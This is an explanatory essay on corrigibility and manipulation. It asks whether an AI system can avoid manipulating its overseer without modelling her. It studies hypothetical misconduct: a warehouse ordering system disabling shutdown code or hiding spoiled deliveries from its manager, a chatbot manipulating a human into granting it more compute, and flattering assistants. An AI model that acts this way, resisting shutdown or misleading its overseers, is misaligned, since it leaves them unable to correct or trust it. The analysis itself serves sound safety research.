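# Whether an AI system can avoid manipulating its overseer without representing the overseer

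## The overseer, the button and the question

In AI safety research, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating its overseer, the person or group entitled to correct it or switch it off. Researchers mostly study the problem using a shutdown button, which stands for any signal by which the overseer tells the system to stop (the shutdown instruction). Some design methods make a system indifferent to the button, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. They do this without any description of the person who presses it. It is much less clear that a system could avoid manipulating that person without such a description.

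Suppose a wholesaler puts an AI system in charge of ordering stock for a warehouse. Every evening the system sends a report to the manager responsible for its work. She reads it and, if she thinks something has gone wrong, presses a button that stops the system. The system's score is the value of the orders it fills, so it scores nothing more once it stops. The system could defeat the button in two ways. It could disable the mechanism, for instance by deleting the code that the button triggers. Or it could leave the mechanism intact and change what the manager believes, for instance by omitting a week of spoiled deliveries from the report so that she sees no reason to press the button.

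*Corrigibility*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), lists ways a capable system might avoid being shut down. These include disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the press, psychologically manipulating the programmers, and building new agents that have no button. The system needs no ill will to do these things, because a system that maximises almost any utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number) will do better by staying in operation. A later account from the institute's side, reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, describes the opposite incentive. If shutting down scores better than carrying on, the system has an incentive to get the button pressed, and it can do this by scaring the user. In either case, manipulating the person may be the easiest way to control whether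 the button is pressed.

The same account expresses some regret about using the button as an illustration. The researchers wanted a system that takes one more yes-or-no answer from people and adjusts its aims accordingly, without first steering people towards the answer that is easiest to satisfy.

### The four conditions

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they name four things that this must include:

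1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

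Only the ban on manipulation and deception mentions the programmers' minds. An engineer can check that a switch works, or that a new subsystem responds to it, without considering what the programmers think. The duty to report a breakage comes close to being an exception, but a system can fulfil it by sending a true message, whatever the reader makes of it. Deceiving someone, however, means giving them a false belief, so the same report may deceive one manager but not another who walked round the warehouse that morning.

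Soares and colleagues set down five requirements for a utility function. It must reward shutting down after the button is pressed, give no incentive to prevent a press, give none to cause one, favour building new agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise have the system pursue its normal task. Their mathematical model leaves out what the programmers think and includes only the probability that they press the button, given what the system did beforehand. To study resistance to the button, they consider an action that makes the system do worse at its task but lowers that probability. Deceiving the programmers and jamming the button are both such actions. They point out that some honest conduct is too, since a system may take extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible, and the programmers may then feel less need to press. The probability of a press is therefore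 not enough to tell whether the programmers have been reassured honestly or deceived.

In a machine ethics workshop paper, Nayebi (2026) still defines corrigibility by paraphrasing these five requirements.

Soares and colleagues considered defining manipulation and penalizing it, which might bring the minds back in, but they thought this approach generally unsatisfactory. As long as the system gains from the programmers' mistaken belief, the penalty only gives it a reason to search for ways of producing that belief that the definition doesn't cover. They argue that nobody should build a system that runs this search, even if the search is sure to fail. They wanted a system with no such incentive in the first place, so it is important to say exactly what an incentive is.

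### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It has a box for the decision the system makes, a box for its score, and a box for each other variable that matters. An arrow from one box to another means that the one directly affects the other, and the arrows never form a loop. For the warehouse the main line is

decision → report → manager's belief → button → score

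with one more arrow straight from the decision to the score, because the orders earn points whether or not anybody reads about them.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of this kind to define an instrumental control incentive, or an incentive to influence a variable. *Incentives from a causal perspective* (Everitt, Fox and colleagues) explains the idea with a hypothetical in which the system has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through the variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the copy confined to X affects the score, the system has an incentive to influence X.

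Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let the score be 10 if the system runs on and 0 if the manager stops it. After a candid report she presses with probability one half, after a flattering one with probability one tenth. The flattering report is then the best choice, with an expected score of 9 against 5. Now leave the flattering report in place for every other purpose, but let the manager believe what she would have believed after the candid one. The expected score drops from 9 to 5. All of the gain came by way of her belief, so there is an incentive to influence it. In symbols, there is an incentive over X when, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

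E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where U is the score and both sides take as given what the system has observed.

Often one can do without the numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved, for problems with a single decision, that a diagram allows an incentive to influence X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. The reasoning is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X stays as it was whatever the system does. If no path leads from X to the score, X may change but the score will not change on its account. And where there is a complete path, one can always choose the numbers so that each box on it copies the one before, in which case the score depends on X. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, while a path that is present shows only that the incentive is possible. (Had the manager pressed equally often after either report,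 the drawing would look the same and flattery would gain nothing.)

The path has to start at the decision because a system can benefit from an outcome it cannot cause. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program, which would benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation but usually cannot cause it. An earlier definition still counted this as an incentive, and so overstated what shapes the program's play.

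In the warehouse, the report, the belief and the button all lie on a path from decision to score, so the system may have an incentive to influence each of them. The standard example in this literature, a recommender system, has the same structure. The system picks posts, the posts shift the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks that make up the score. Everitt and colleagues observe that if emotional users click more predictably, the system may score higher by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

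Carey and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot rank one incentive as stronger than another and that it needs the causal relations to be known. They describe incentive analysis as a way to predict an agent's behaviour, imperfectly, "without knowing its implementation details", on the assumption that the agent is smart enough to do what serves its goals. Leaving out those details is convenient for most purposes, but it matters a good deal for the question about overseers. The manager's belief has a box in the diagram because she is in the office reading reports, and it would have that box even if nothing inside the system corresponded to her.

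### Three claims about the manager

With the diagram it is possible to pull apart three claims that people often run together:

- The system has no incentive to influence the button.
- The system has no incentive to influence the person.
- The person is in fact not manipulated.

An indifference method secures the claim about the button by compensating the system for a shutdown, or by having it plan as though its actions could not affect the shutdown instruction. Either way, paths from decision to score no longer count if they pass through the button. In the diagram so far, this also removes the incentive to influence the manager's belief, which could affect the score only through the button. But suppose the manager also sets the monthly purchasing budget, and a larger budget means more orders filled. A second path, decision → report → belief → budget → score, then bypasses the button. Flattering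 reports raise the score again, so the system has an incentive to mislead the manager even though it is indifferent to the button.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, found a gap of this sort even under stricter requirements. Their running example is a chatbot rewarded in training for the time a person spends talking to it. They define a class of systems that meet three conditions. Such a system always obeys a shutdown instruction, can stop at any time without leaving the human worse off than a neutral baseline, and ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever the available information suggests that continuing is worse than stopping. It cannot use threats or deception to escape shutdown, but it can still manipulate the person's mood, preferences, or instructions about other things, as long as it also does enough good to be worth keeping on. Carey and Everitt imagine one that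 cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power.

Now suppose head office sets the manager's budget a year ahead, so that her belief can no longer affect the score. She still reads the report every evening, so the arrow from report to belief remains. If the score includes a small penalty for report length, the system may settle on short reports that give the totals but leave out the spoiled deliveries. She would then conclude that all is well, even though the system had no incentive to make her believe it.

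The definition in *Agent Incentives* excludes such side effects, even if every optimal policy has them. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) introduces a separate concept, the impact incentive, for cases where doing the task as well as possible changes a variable relative to some baseline, whether or not the change helps the score. Its graphical test is looser because X and the score need only be downstream of the decision, with no path required from X to the score. The manager's belief meets this test. Carey's example is a recommender whose most persuasive videos are also the ones the user already prefers to click on. The videos shift the user's preferences, but the system would have shown the same videos even if those preferences had stayed the same.

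The short report may not count as manipulation if manipulation requires an aim. Soares and colleagues wrote that the system must not *attempt* to manipulate or deceive, and Carey and Everitt draw attention to the word "attempt". On that reading the short report breaks no rule, though the manager still fails to press a button she would have pressed had she known. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) says that the lack of an incentive is enough protection if the state in question is stable, meaning that influence without a systematic push behind it does no serious damage. A manager's picture of the warehouse seems unlikely to be stable in this sense when the system's own reports are her main source for it.

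Whether a system has an incentive can depend on how one draws the system. Carey gives the example of a program that learns by Q-learning, a method of estimating how much reward each action will bring in each situation. If we draw the whole program as an agent that chooses actions for the sake of reward, the future state of its surroundings lies on a path to the score. If we draw only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate as the agent, the effect on that state becomes a side effect. The program is the same in both drawings, and Carey warns that a harmful influence may be finely tuned to the objective in either case. So if someone reports that a system has no incentive to influence its overseer, it is fair to ask which part of the program they drew as the agent.

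Conversely, a system can have a strong incentive to manipulate the manager and still not do so if it is too crude to discover the flattering report.

### What the system itself contains

The diagram so far describes the actual warehouse. The system may contain something like a diagram of its own, and any difference between the two matters when we discuss what the system intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the path test for an incentive to influence also applies to intention. Carey adds that we assess an incentive in a model of how things really are, but an intention in a model of what the agent believes. If the system's own model includes orders, deliveries and reports but not the manager or her reactions, then by this definition the system cannot intend to change her mind, even though the real office still has a path through her mind to the budget.

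This mismatch raises the question about overseers and representation, which has two parts. The first is whether the overseer is safer when the system lacks a human model, meaning information from which someone could predict people's beliefs, preferences or reactions. An obvious reason to think so is that fitting a misleading report to this manager's blind spots (targeted manipulation) requires information about those blind spots. Yet a system that only tallies which reports preceded a larger budget might arrive at the flattering ones by trial and error, and it is not obvious whether such a tally already amounts to a model of her.

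The other half of the question is whether the same lack keeps the system from noticing the influence it has anyway. The short report misinforms the manager although the system gains nothing from her belief, which makes this a case of incidental influence. A system with no box for her belief has no evident way to detect that it has misinformed her, let alone to add the missing line about the spoiled deliveries.

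## What makes an influence manipulative

The short report leaves the manager with a false picture of her warehouse. Whether the system has manipulated her depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers dispute. Some definitions require intentions about another mind, which a system with no notion of people could not have. Others are based on how the influence works or what it achieves, and one of these is broad enough to include influence by plants.

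Five cases bring out the differences:

- A car salesman paints over a rusted chassis and says nothing about it, and the customer buys the car.
- An orchid grows flowers that look and smell like a female wasp. A male tries to mate with one and leaves carrying pollen.
- A news feed whose training rewards clicks over many months makes its readers' tastes narrower, and readers with narrow tastes are easier to predict.
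- A doctor truthfully tells a patient that his tumour has grown, and he agrees to an operation he had refused.
- An AI assistant praises weak essays because users gave high ratings to praise during its training.

### Intentions about another mind

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making. The person may be unaware of the influence, or it may defeat assumptions that people can usually rely on. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had objected that it is too hard to specify what must be in the open, such as whether a government that orders graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there, and that this is enough. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had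 paid officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead.

The manipulator must also intend the influence to be hidden, because people expect accidents and natural causes to shape their choices unnoticed but do not expect deliberate meddling. The attempt must succeed too, but success is hard to prove, so Susser and colleagues mostly discuss manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to end in manipulation. These strategies typically target people who have a particular weakness and exploit it, though only hiddenness is strictly necessary. To exploit people's vulnerabilities, one "must know something about what those vulnerabilities are". On this account, targeted manipulation needs something like a model of the human, but a hidden influence aimed at nobody in particular can still be manipulation.

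The salesman manipulates his customer. The doctor speaks openly and does not manipulate her patient. The orchid, the feed and the assistant all work on their targets in ways the targets are unlikely to notice, but none of them intends to hide anything, so none of them manipulates. (The company that runs the feed might.)

Some manipulation seems to happen in plain view, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its March 2026 revision, gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples, and a guilt trip is fairly hard to miss. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, adds that under the success condition, whether the salesman manipulates his customer depends on how alert she is. If she spots the rust, he has not manipulated her, even though he acted just as he would have if she had missed it. Klenk worries that policymakers would then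 find it easier to educate customers than to restrain salesmen. The concept of a manipulative practice partly answers this objection, because whether the salesman's practice is manipulative depends on what he should have expected.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of another person's levers away from its ideal setting, even if the attempt fails. The influence does not have to be hidden.

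There is no agreed standard for which emotion is appropriate or which fact is relevant, so Noggle measures the ideal by what the influencer thinks would be ideal for the other person. This makes manipulation like lying, which also depends on what the speaker believes, and it means that people can always tell whether they are manipulating. On this account, sincere influence is never manipulation. A racist who stirs up fears he thinks are justified is not manipulating, though he may be doing something worse. A child who sulks because she believes her wishes matter more than everyone else's is not manipulating either.

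This definition requires more of the manipulator's mind than the others considered here. Noggle imagines Smith making Jones very angry. To tell whether Smith acted manipulatively, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects his own conduct to have. A system with no information about people has no such beliefs or expectations. The flattering assistant may well contain an estimate of the essay's quality, and may praise an essay it rates as poor, but that is still not an attempt to give the writer a false belief.

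Manipulation can be defined in terms of ideals without requiring intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways typically or likely not in her self-interest. As worded, this definition doesn't require the influencer to have any particular belief. It might even cover the short report, depending on what "directly" means.

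### Carelessness and animal signals

Klenk thinks that what unites open and hidden manipulation is carelessness. On his definition, M aims to manipulate S if and only if two things are true:

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method.
2. M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

The test for the second condition is whether M would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. A meditation app's reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they bring users' reasons for meditating to mind, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app. Parents who use whatever works on a small child also count as manipulating, as do many sellers. Klenk accepts this because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

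Whether the doctor manipulated her patient now depends on why she mentioned the tumour's growth. She manipulated him if she would have said anything to get his signature, even though everything she said was true, but not if she mentioned the growth because it was a reason to operate.

The feed and the assistant easily meet the second condition, since a reward for clicks or ratings does not depend on whether a post or a compliment reveals a reason. Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to do better, writing in 2021 that most artificially intelligent machines could not grasp causation, let alone the relation between a reason and what it is a reason for. Language models now discuss people's reasons at length, so his doubt applies less well to them than to a feed or an ordering system. A system with no notion of minds, including its overseer's, cannot manipulate under the two definitions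 that depend on intention, but under Klenk's the same lack may make its influence manipulative, because a system that cannot represent reasons cannot choose a method for revealing them.

Klenk's condition still requires an aim, and the aim has to concern a person. A feed that pursues clicks arguably aims for readers to click. The warehouse system might aim only for the button to stay up, and the condition does not settle whether that counts as aiming for the manager not to press it. If it does, a system can manipulate her without representing her. Otherwise, a system that does not represent people avoids counting as manipulative under this definition too. The orchid has no aims, so it falls outside the definition either way.

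Biologists who study animal signals use "manipulation" in a sense that requires no aim. In the tradition of Krebs and Dawkins's *Animal signals* (1984), a signal is manipulative when it gets another animal to act for the signaller's benefit, whatever goes on inside the signaller. They wrote that mind-reading is "not a necessary prerequisite for the evolution of manipulation", though probably a common one. They meant mind-reading by the victim. An animal whose senses are tuned to reading others gives those others a way to act on its nervous system.

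An orchid can exploit male wasps without any part of it representing a wasp. The wasps find females by scent and shape, and over many generations the orchids that drew more males left more offspring. The manager is in a similar position to the wasps when she infers the state of the warehouse from a report. A flattering report takes effect through her habit of inference, and the system can come to exploit that habit without containing a description of it, provided that some process keeps the reports that work.

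Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, adapt this approach to AI systems, though they define deception, a narrower notion. A signal is deceptive if

- the receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain,
- that action is a rational response to the belief the receiver has formed, and
- the belief diverges from the signaller's own.

They say this avoids attributing intention to the system. But the third condition refers to what the signaller believes, so strictly speaking an orchid, which has no beliefs, cannot deceive. Their summary refers instead to beliefs that depart from reality, and under that wording an orchid can deceive. The difference would matter for a simple ordering system whose only beliefs are about stock.

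Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from lucky error by looking for a pattern, without asking about intent. A model that invents a reference and happens to please the user has made a mistake. Such false statements count as deception if they become more likely as the reward for them increases, recur in similar contexts, and measurably change what the receiver believes and does. Chen and colleagues count flattery at the expense of accuracy as a form of deception.

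### Reading intent off behaviour

Carroll, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, try to keep intent in the definition without having to look for it inside the machine. They describe four axes along which notions of manipulation differ:

- Incentive: whether changing a person's behaviour raises the reward that the system receives in training. The usual tool for this is the path test on a causal influence diagram.
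- Intent: whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of the specific ways in which the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: whether the person would have been better off, on balance, without the influence.

Under the definition they then propose, a system manipulates when it appears to be deliberately and covertly pursuing an incentive to change a human or another agent. The definition leaves out harm, partly because measuring harm requires a contentious baseline. To say that the feed harmed a reader, we have to decide what her tastes would have become without it, and whether "without it" means a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed. Covertness is also hard to measure, because users may misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether it changed them may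 prompt them to say yes.

On this reading, a system's behaviour determines whether it has intent. Even a lookup table (a fixed list giving a response for each situation) can have intent if its entries are those an optimal planner would have chosen. Carroll and colleagues judge that a table is manipulative if it covertly influences everyone it interacts with, in varied settings, but probably not if it influences one person in one setting and otherwise responds at random.

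The distinction keeps the definition from covering everything. Any behaviour x is optimal for some objective, such as the f with f(x) = 1 and f(y) = 0 for every other behaviour y. If any objective counted, every system that influences anyone would be acting "as if" it wanted to. One remedy is to count only objectives that describe the behaviour more briefly than a list of the behaviour itself. "Keep people watching" briefly describes what the first table does, but no such short description fits the second, because the objective would have to name the single person and setting.

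Another test, which Carroll and colleagues take from work on identifying agents, is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. As with the Q-learning program, the result can depend on whether we count the finished product or the process that shaped it as the agent. If male wasps came to prefer a different scent, an individual orchid would keep producing the old one, but its lineage might adapt over generations. Similarly, the assistant might drop the praise when a user prefers bluntness, or it might do so only after more training.

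The five definitions treat the cases as follows.

| Case | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Carelessness | Animal signals | As-if intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orchid | No intent | No intent | No aim | Yes | Doubtful |
| News feed | Only if its operator intends to hide the influence | No intent | Yes, if it has an aim for its readers | Yes | Yes |
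| Doctor | No | No | No, if she spoke to give a reason | No, if the signal must mislead | No |
| Flattering assistant | No intent | No, unless it means to mislead | Yes, if it has an aim for its users | Yes | Yes, if it flatters across many situations |

They agree about the salesman and, with some provisos, about the doctor, but they disagree about the three cases in which no human does the influencing.

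### What each definition gains and loses

If manipulation requires an intention about another mind, a system with no notion of minds cannot manipulate, and we can know this without observing its behavior. This definition fits how people assign blame. It distinguishes a swindler from someone who repeats a falsehood in good faith, and explains why people resent being manipulated more than being misled by accident.

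This conclusion does not protect the manager. If the warehouse system arrives at flattering reports by trial and error, she is misled as badly as the salesman's customer, even though the definition does not count it as manipulation. An engineer who calls the system incapable of manipulation in this sense is describing what the system contains, which does not settle how it will affect her. The definition is also hard to apply in practice. Noggle concedes that it is seldom possible to be sure whether a stranger is acting manipulatively, and he recommends that people examine their own intentions instead of blaming others. That advice has no obvious equivalent for an ordering system.

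The signalling approach lets an outsider test for manipulation by changing the signals and watching what the receiver does, but it is too broad. Without the requirement that the signal misleads, a doctor who earns a fee from an operation would count as manipulating her patient by telling him the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some evolutionary psychologists use "manipulation" as roughly a synonym for "influence". It allows that a neutral term may suit the study of how organisms affect one another, but a neutral term doesn't distinguish objectionable influence from any other kind.

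Even the signalling approach is too narrow for the overseer's purposes in another respect, because it requires the signaller to gain, and the system with the short report gains nothing from what the manager believes or does. The report also doesn't count as manipulation under the tests of carelessness and as-if intent, because the system neither aims at her belief nor behaves as though it did. So proving that a system never manipulates its overseer, by any of the definitions in the table, would not rule out reports like this one.

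Klenk's definition usefully covers careless uses of the truth and manipulation done openly. But it depends on the word "disregard", which applies most naturally to someone who could have paid attention, such as a negligent driver who could have looked at the road. It is less clear that a program with no means of representing reasons disregards them, and if it does not, the definition does not cover the simplest systems.

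Some philosophers doubt that any exact condition can define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 book by Shlomo Cohen, who treats manipulation as a cluster of features such as exploiting weaknesses, lacking transparency and getting into the target's head. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, so there is no sharp boundary. Barnhill concludes from the disputes that, for many purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem. In the overseer's case, the feature is that the system's conduct has left her with a worse basis for deciding whether to stop it. Whether anything intended this is a separate question, which matters for predicting what the system will do next.

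### Where law and evaluators draw the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. Either objective or effect is also enough under the Act as adopted in 2024, so nobody has to show that a person or a system set out to distort behaviour. But the word "purposefully" suggests that intent still matters, and a regulator has to decide what makes a technique purposeful when a training process discovered it. Franklin and colleagues propose the behavioural notion of intent from Carroll and colleagues, which would let regulators apply the rule to a feed or an assistant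 without establishing how it works internally.

The draft also requires that the technique appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be likely to cause significant harm. Praise for a weak essay would rarely meet these conditions. Franklin and colleagues also point out that the draft protects behaviour but does not mention preferences. A feed that changes its readers' tastes now and their behaviour much later could therefore escape the rule. A separate clause of the draft covers exploiting the vulnerabilities of a person or group, including "known or predicted personality traits". This is close to targeted manipulation, and a system that predicts such traits has a human model.

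Evaluators face the same choice between examining conduct and examining results. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. They distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning whether or not it works, from outcome harm, which follows if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. They read the AI Act as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, but argue that testing before release must also cover the process, because the model's conduct is what testers can reliably observe at that stage.

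Researchers ran nine studies of the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model or turned over information cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they rated their view again and were asked to act on it in several ways, including one that involved money. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive or invent facts.

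Akbulut and colleagues measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and outcome harm by comparing changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour with those in the card condition. They call the outcome measure persuasive efficacy, because a participant may have responded to honest arguments in the same conversation. The model could manipulate when prompted and could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of cues did not consistently predict how likely it was to succeed, so counting cues is a poor substitute for measuring the effect on the person.

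The definition includes the word "deliberately", but neither measurement requires finding a deliberate act inside the model. The intention comes from the researchers, who gave the model a goal concerning the participant's views in both conditions. The experiment does not test a system like the one in the warehouse, which nobody has told to change anyone's mind.

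## What it means to represent an overseer

Information about an overseer can be in the objective that the designers write, in what the system has learned, or in the process that trains and selects it. The claim that a system does not represent its overseer means something different in each case. The warehouse system's score contains no term for the manager, but information about her could still be in either of the other two places.

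The objective is the easiest to check. The engineer can read the scoring rule and see that it counts filled orders and doesn't refer to the manager, as it would if it gave points for her approval. But the rule doesn't show what the system knows about her. A system scored on orders may learn a great deal about her because she controls the budget, and one scored on her approval may be too simple to learn more than which three reports she liked.

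To find out what the system has learned, the engineer has to test its behaviour or look at its internal workings. The claim that the system does not represent the overseer is therefore empirical, and further training can make it false even if nobody changes the objective.

Training can shape a system around its overseer's reactions even if neither the objective nor the finished system describes her. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, describes designers who run a system in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), reject versions whose output looks wrong to them, debug and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the designers fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it a weaker pressure than optimisation inside the system, which operates more often. Suppose that whenever the manager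 complains about a report, the engineers replace the version that wrote it. After a year, the surviving version may write reports that reassure her because her complaints eliminated earlier versions, even if it contains no description of her.

The manager takes part in this process, so it can work without anyone describing her. The process therefore includes the overseer in nearly every system that people test and correct. To leave the overseer out, designers would have to stop judging output by how it looks to them. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some safety methods might work with purely algorithmic feedback instead of feedback from a person.

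### Grades of what a system learns

People who argue that a system is safe because it has no human model usually mean that it has learned nothing about people. But systems can learn more or less about people, as some possible versions of the warehouse example show.

| What the system has learned | Example | What it can predict | What it cannot predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare button variable | Someone presses on one evening in fifty | How often shutdowns interrupt the work | Whether a particular report makes a press more likely |
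| A table of which outputs win approval | One wording preceded a larger budget four times out of five | The manager's reaction to a wording it has already tried | Her reaction to a new wording |
| A predictor of yes or no answers | A classifier trained on her past verdicts | Whether she would approve a report that nobody has sent yet | Whether she approves because she understands the situation or because she has missed something |
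| A model of beliefs | After the short report, she will think that no deliveries spoiled | Which reports give her a false picture | Which mistakes she would mind, and so what she would do about them |
| A model of values | She would rather lose a sale than sell spoiled food | What she would endorse if she knew the facts | What she believes tonight |

The table of approved outputs barely counts as a human model. The system discussed earlier, which just tallies which reports preceded a larger budget, therefore has a human model, but one that works only for reports it has already tried. The press probabilities in the model that Soares and colleagues used are about as minimal a human model.

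The grades are not strictly ordered. A system could know the manager's values well but not know that tonight's report will mislead her. It could also predict her beliefs accurately without knowing what she wants, so it could not tell whether the truth would make her press the button.

A predictor of people's answers is particularly easy to mistake for a model of their values. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate what they want, such as approving a design after a quick look. A system trained on approval learns about the procedures. The paper's example is a highly accurate predictor of whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that human checks on a system with such a predictor are less independent than they seem.

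### Mutual information

Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed a measure of how much a system contains about people in a conversation that appeared in 2021. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If S is the state of the system and P is what a person does, then

I(S; P) = H(P) − H(P | S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose the manager presses the button on half of all evenings. Someone who knows nothing else faces one bit of uncertainty each evening. If the system's contents would let an inspector predict the press with certainty, the mutual information is one bit. If they allow predictions that are right nine times in ten, it is about half a bit.

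Garrabrant likes this measure because it requires relatively little of the inspector. He thinks that after twenty years of serious effort, researchers might be able to tell a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he sees no hope of telling a system that is trying to manipulate people from one that is reasoning about them for legitimate reasons. If he is right, the practical safeguard is to look for any information about people at all.

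Shah's main claim was that how much a system learns about people depends primarily on its task, and much less on where the training feedback comes from. A system for sales or marketing has to learn about people however its designers train it, while a physics system need not learn much about them, even if people provide the feedback. Shah had in mind methods such as iterated amplification, in which people break hard questions into easier ones and a system learns to reproduce the combined result. He also cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of superhuman scientific work that didn't require a model of humans.

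Garrabrant replied that these methods require more of people than the task does, because people also oversee how the system reaches its answers, and that oversight draws on a great deal that is specific to being human. Shah agreed that this was plausible. Feedback on results can be almost independent of the person giving it (a predicted protein shape is either close to the real one or it isn't). But nobody knows a simple rule for judging reasoning that doesn't depend on humans, so judgements of the system's process contain much information about the judges. Shah's made-up figures were ten times as much human information for physics and about one per cent more for sales.

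Designers could drop the feedback on process and keep the feedback on results. Neither man was enthusiastic about this, because checking the process is much of the point of such methods. But if the overseer of a corrigible system wants to catch bad reasoning early, she has to react to the reasoning, and the system learns about her from those reactions.

Mutual information has defects as a safety measure. It counts bits regardless of what they are about, so the manager's holiday rota may count for more than the fact that she never reads past the first page. It is also symmetric, so if the manager forms her beliefs by reading the system's reports, the system's state carries information about those beliefs even if the system has learned nothing about her. An inspector would have to separate what the system already knew about her from what she learned from it. Mutual information is also hard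 to reduce to zero. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them.

### Theorems that tie competence to models

Whether designers can keep such information out depends partly on whether a system can do its job without it. Several theorems appear to show that a competent system must contain a model of whatever it deals with.

The oldest result is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). It concerns a regulator that responds to a system's state so that the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by entropy. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B. It could lower the entropy by shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it was not optimal. In any given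 state, then, an optimal regulator's actions all lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always taking the same action. The simplest optimal regulator is therefore a function from states to actions, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

They admitted that other optimal regulators are not models, and called those unnecessarily complex. A more serious weakness is that they require very little of a model. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the proof assumes the regulator receives the exact state of the system, so a device that copied its input to its output would count as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues observe in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that a device that took the same action in every state would count too. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are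 unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these attributed beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses. However, the model depends partly on the observer and can be trivial. A doorstop does its job with a single internal state, so the "belief" an observer attributes to it never changes. A warehouse system that sends no reports and does nothing the manager can see is rather like the doorstop. It never manipulates her, and saying that it models her would tell us nothing about it.

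Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator does have to store a proper model. The regulator receives some information early and keeps part of it, and later information determines which task it faces. If it must act optimally on a wide enough range of tasks while storing as little as possible, the stored information must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early information. This is because the regulator cannot discard anything that one of the tasks might require.

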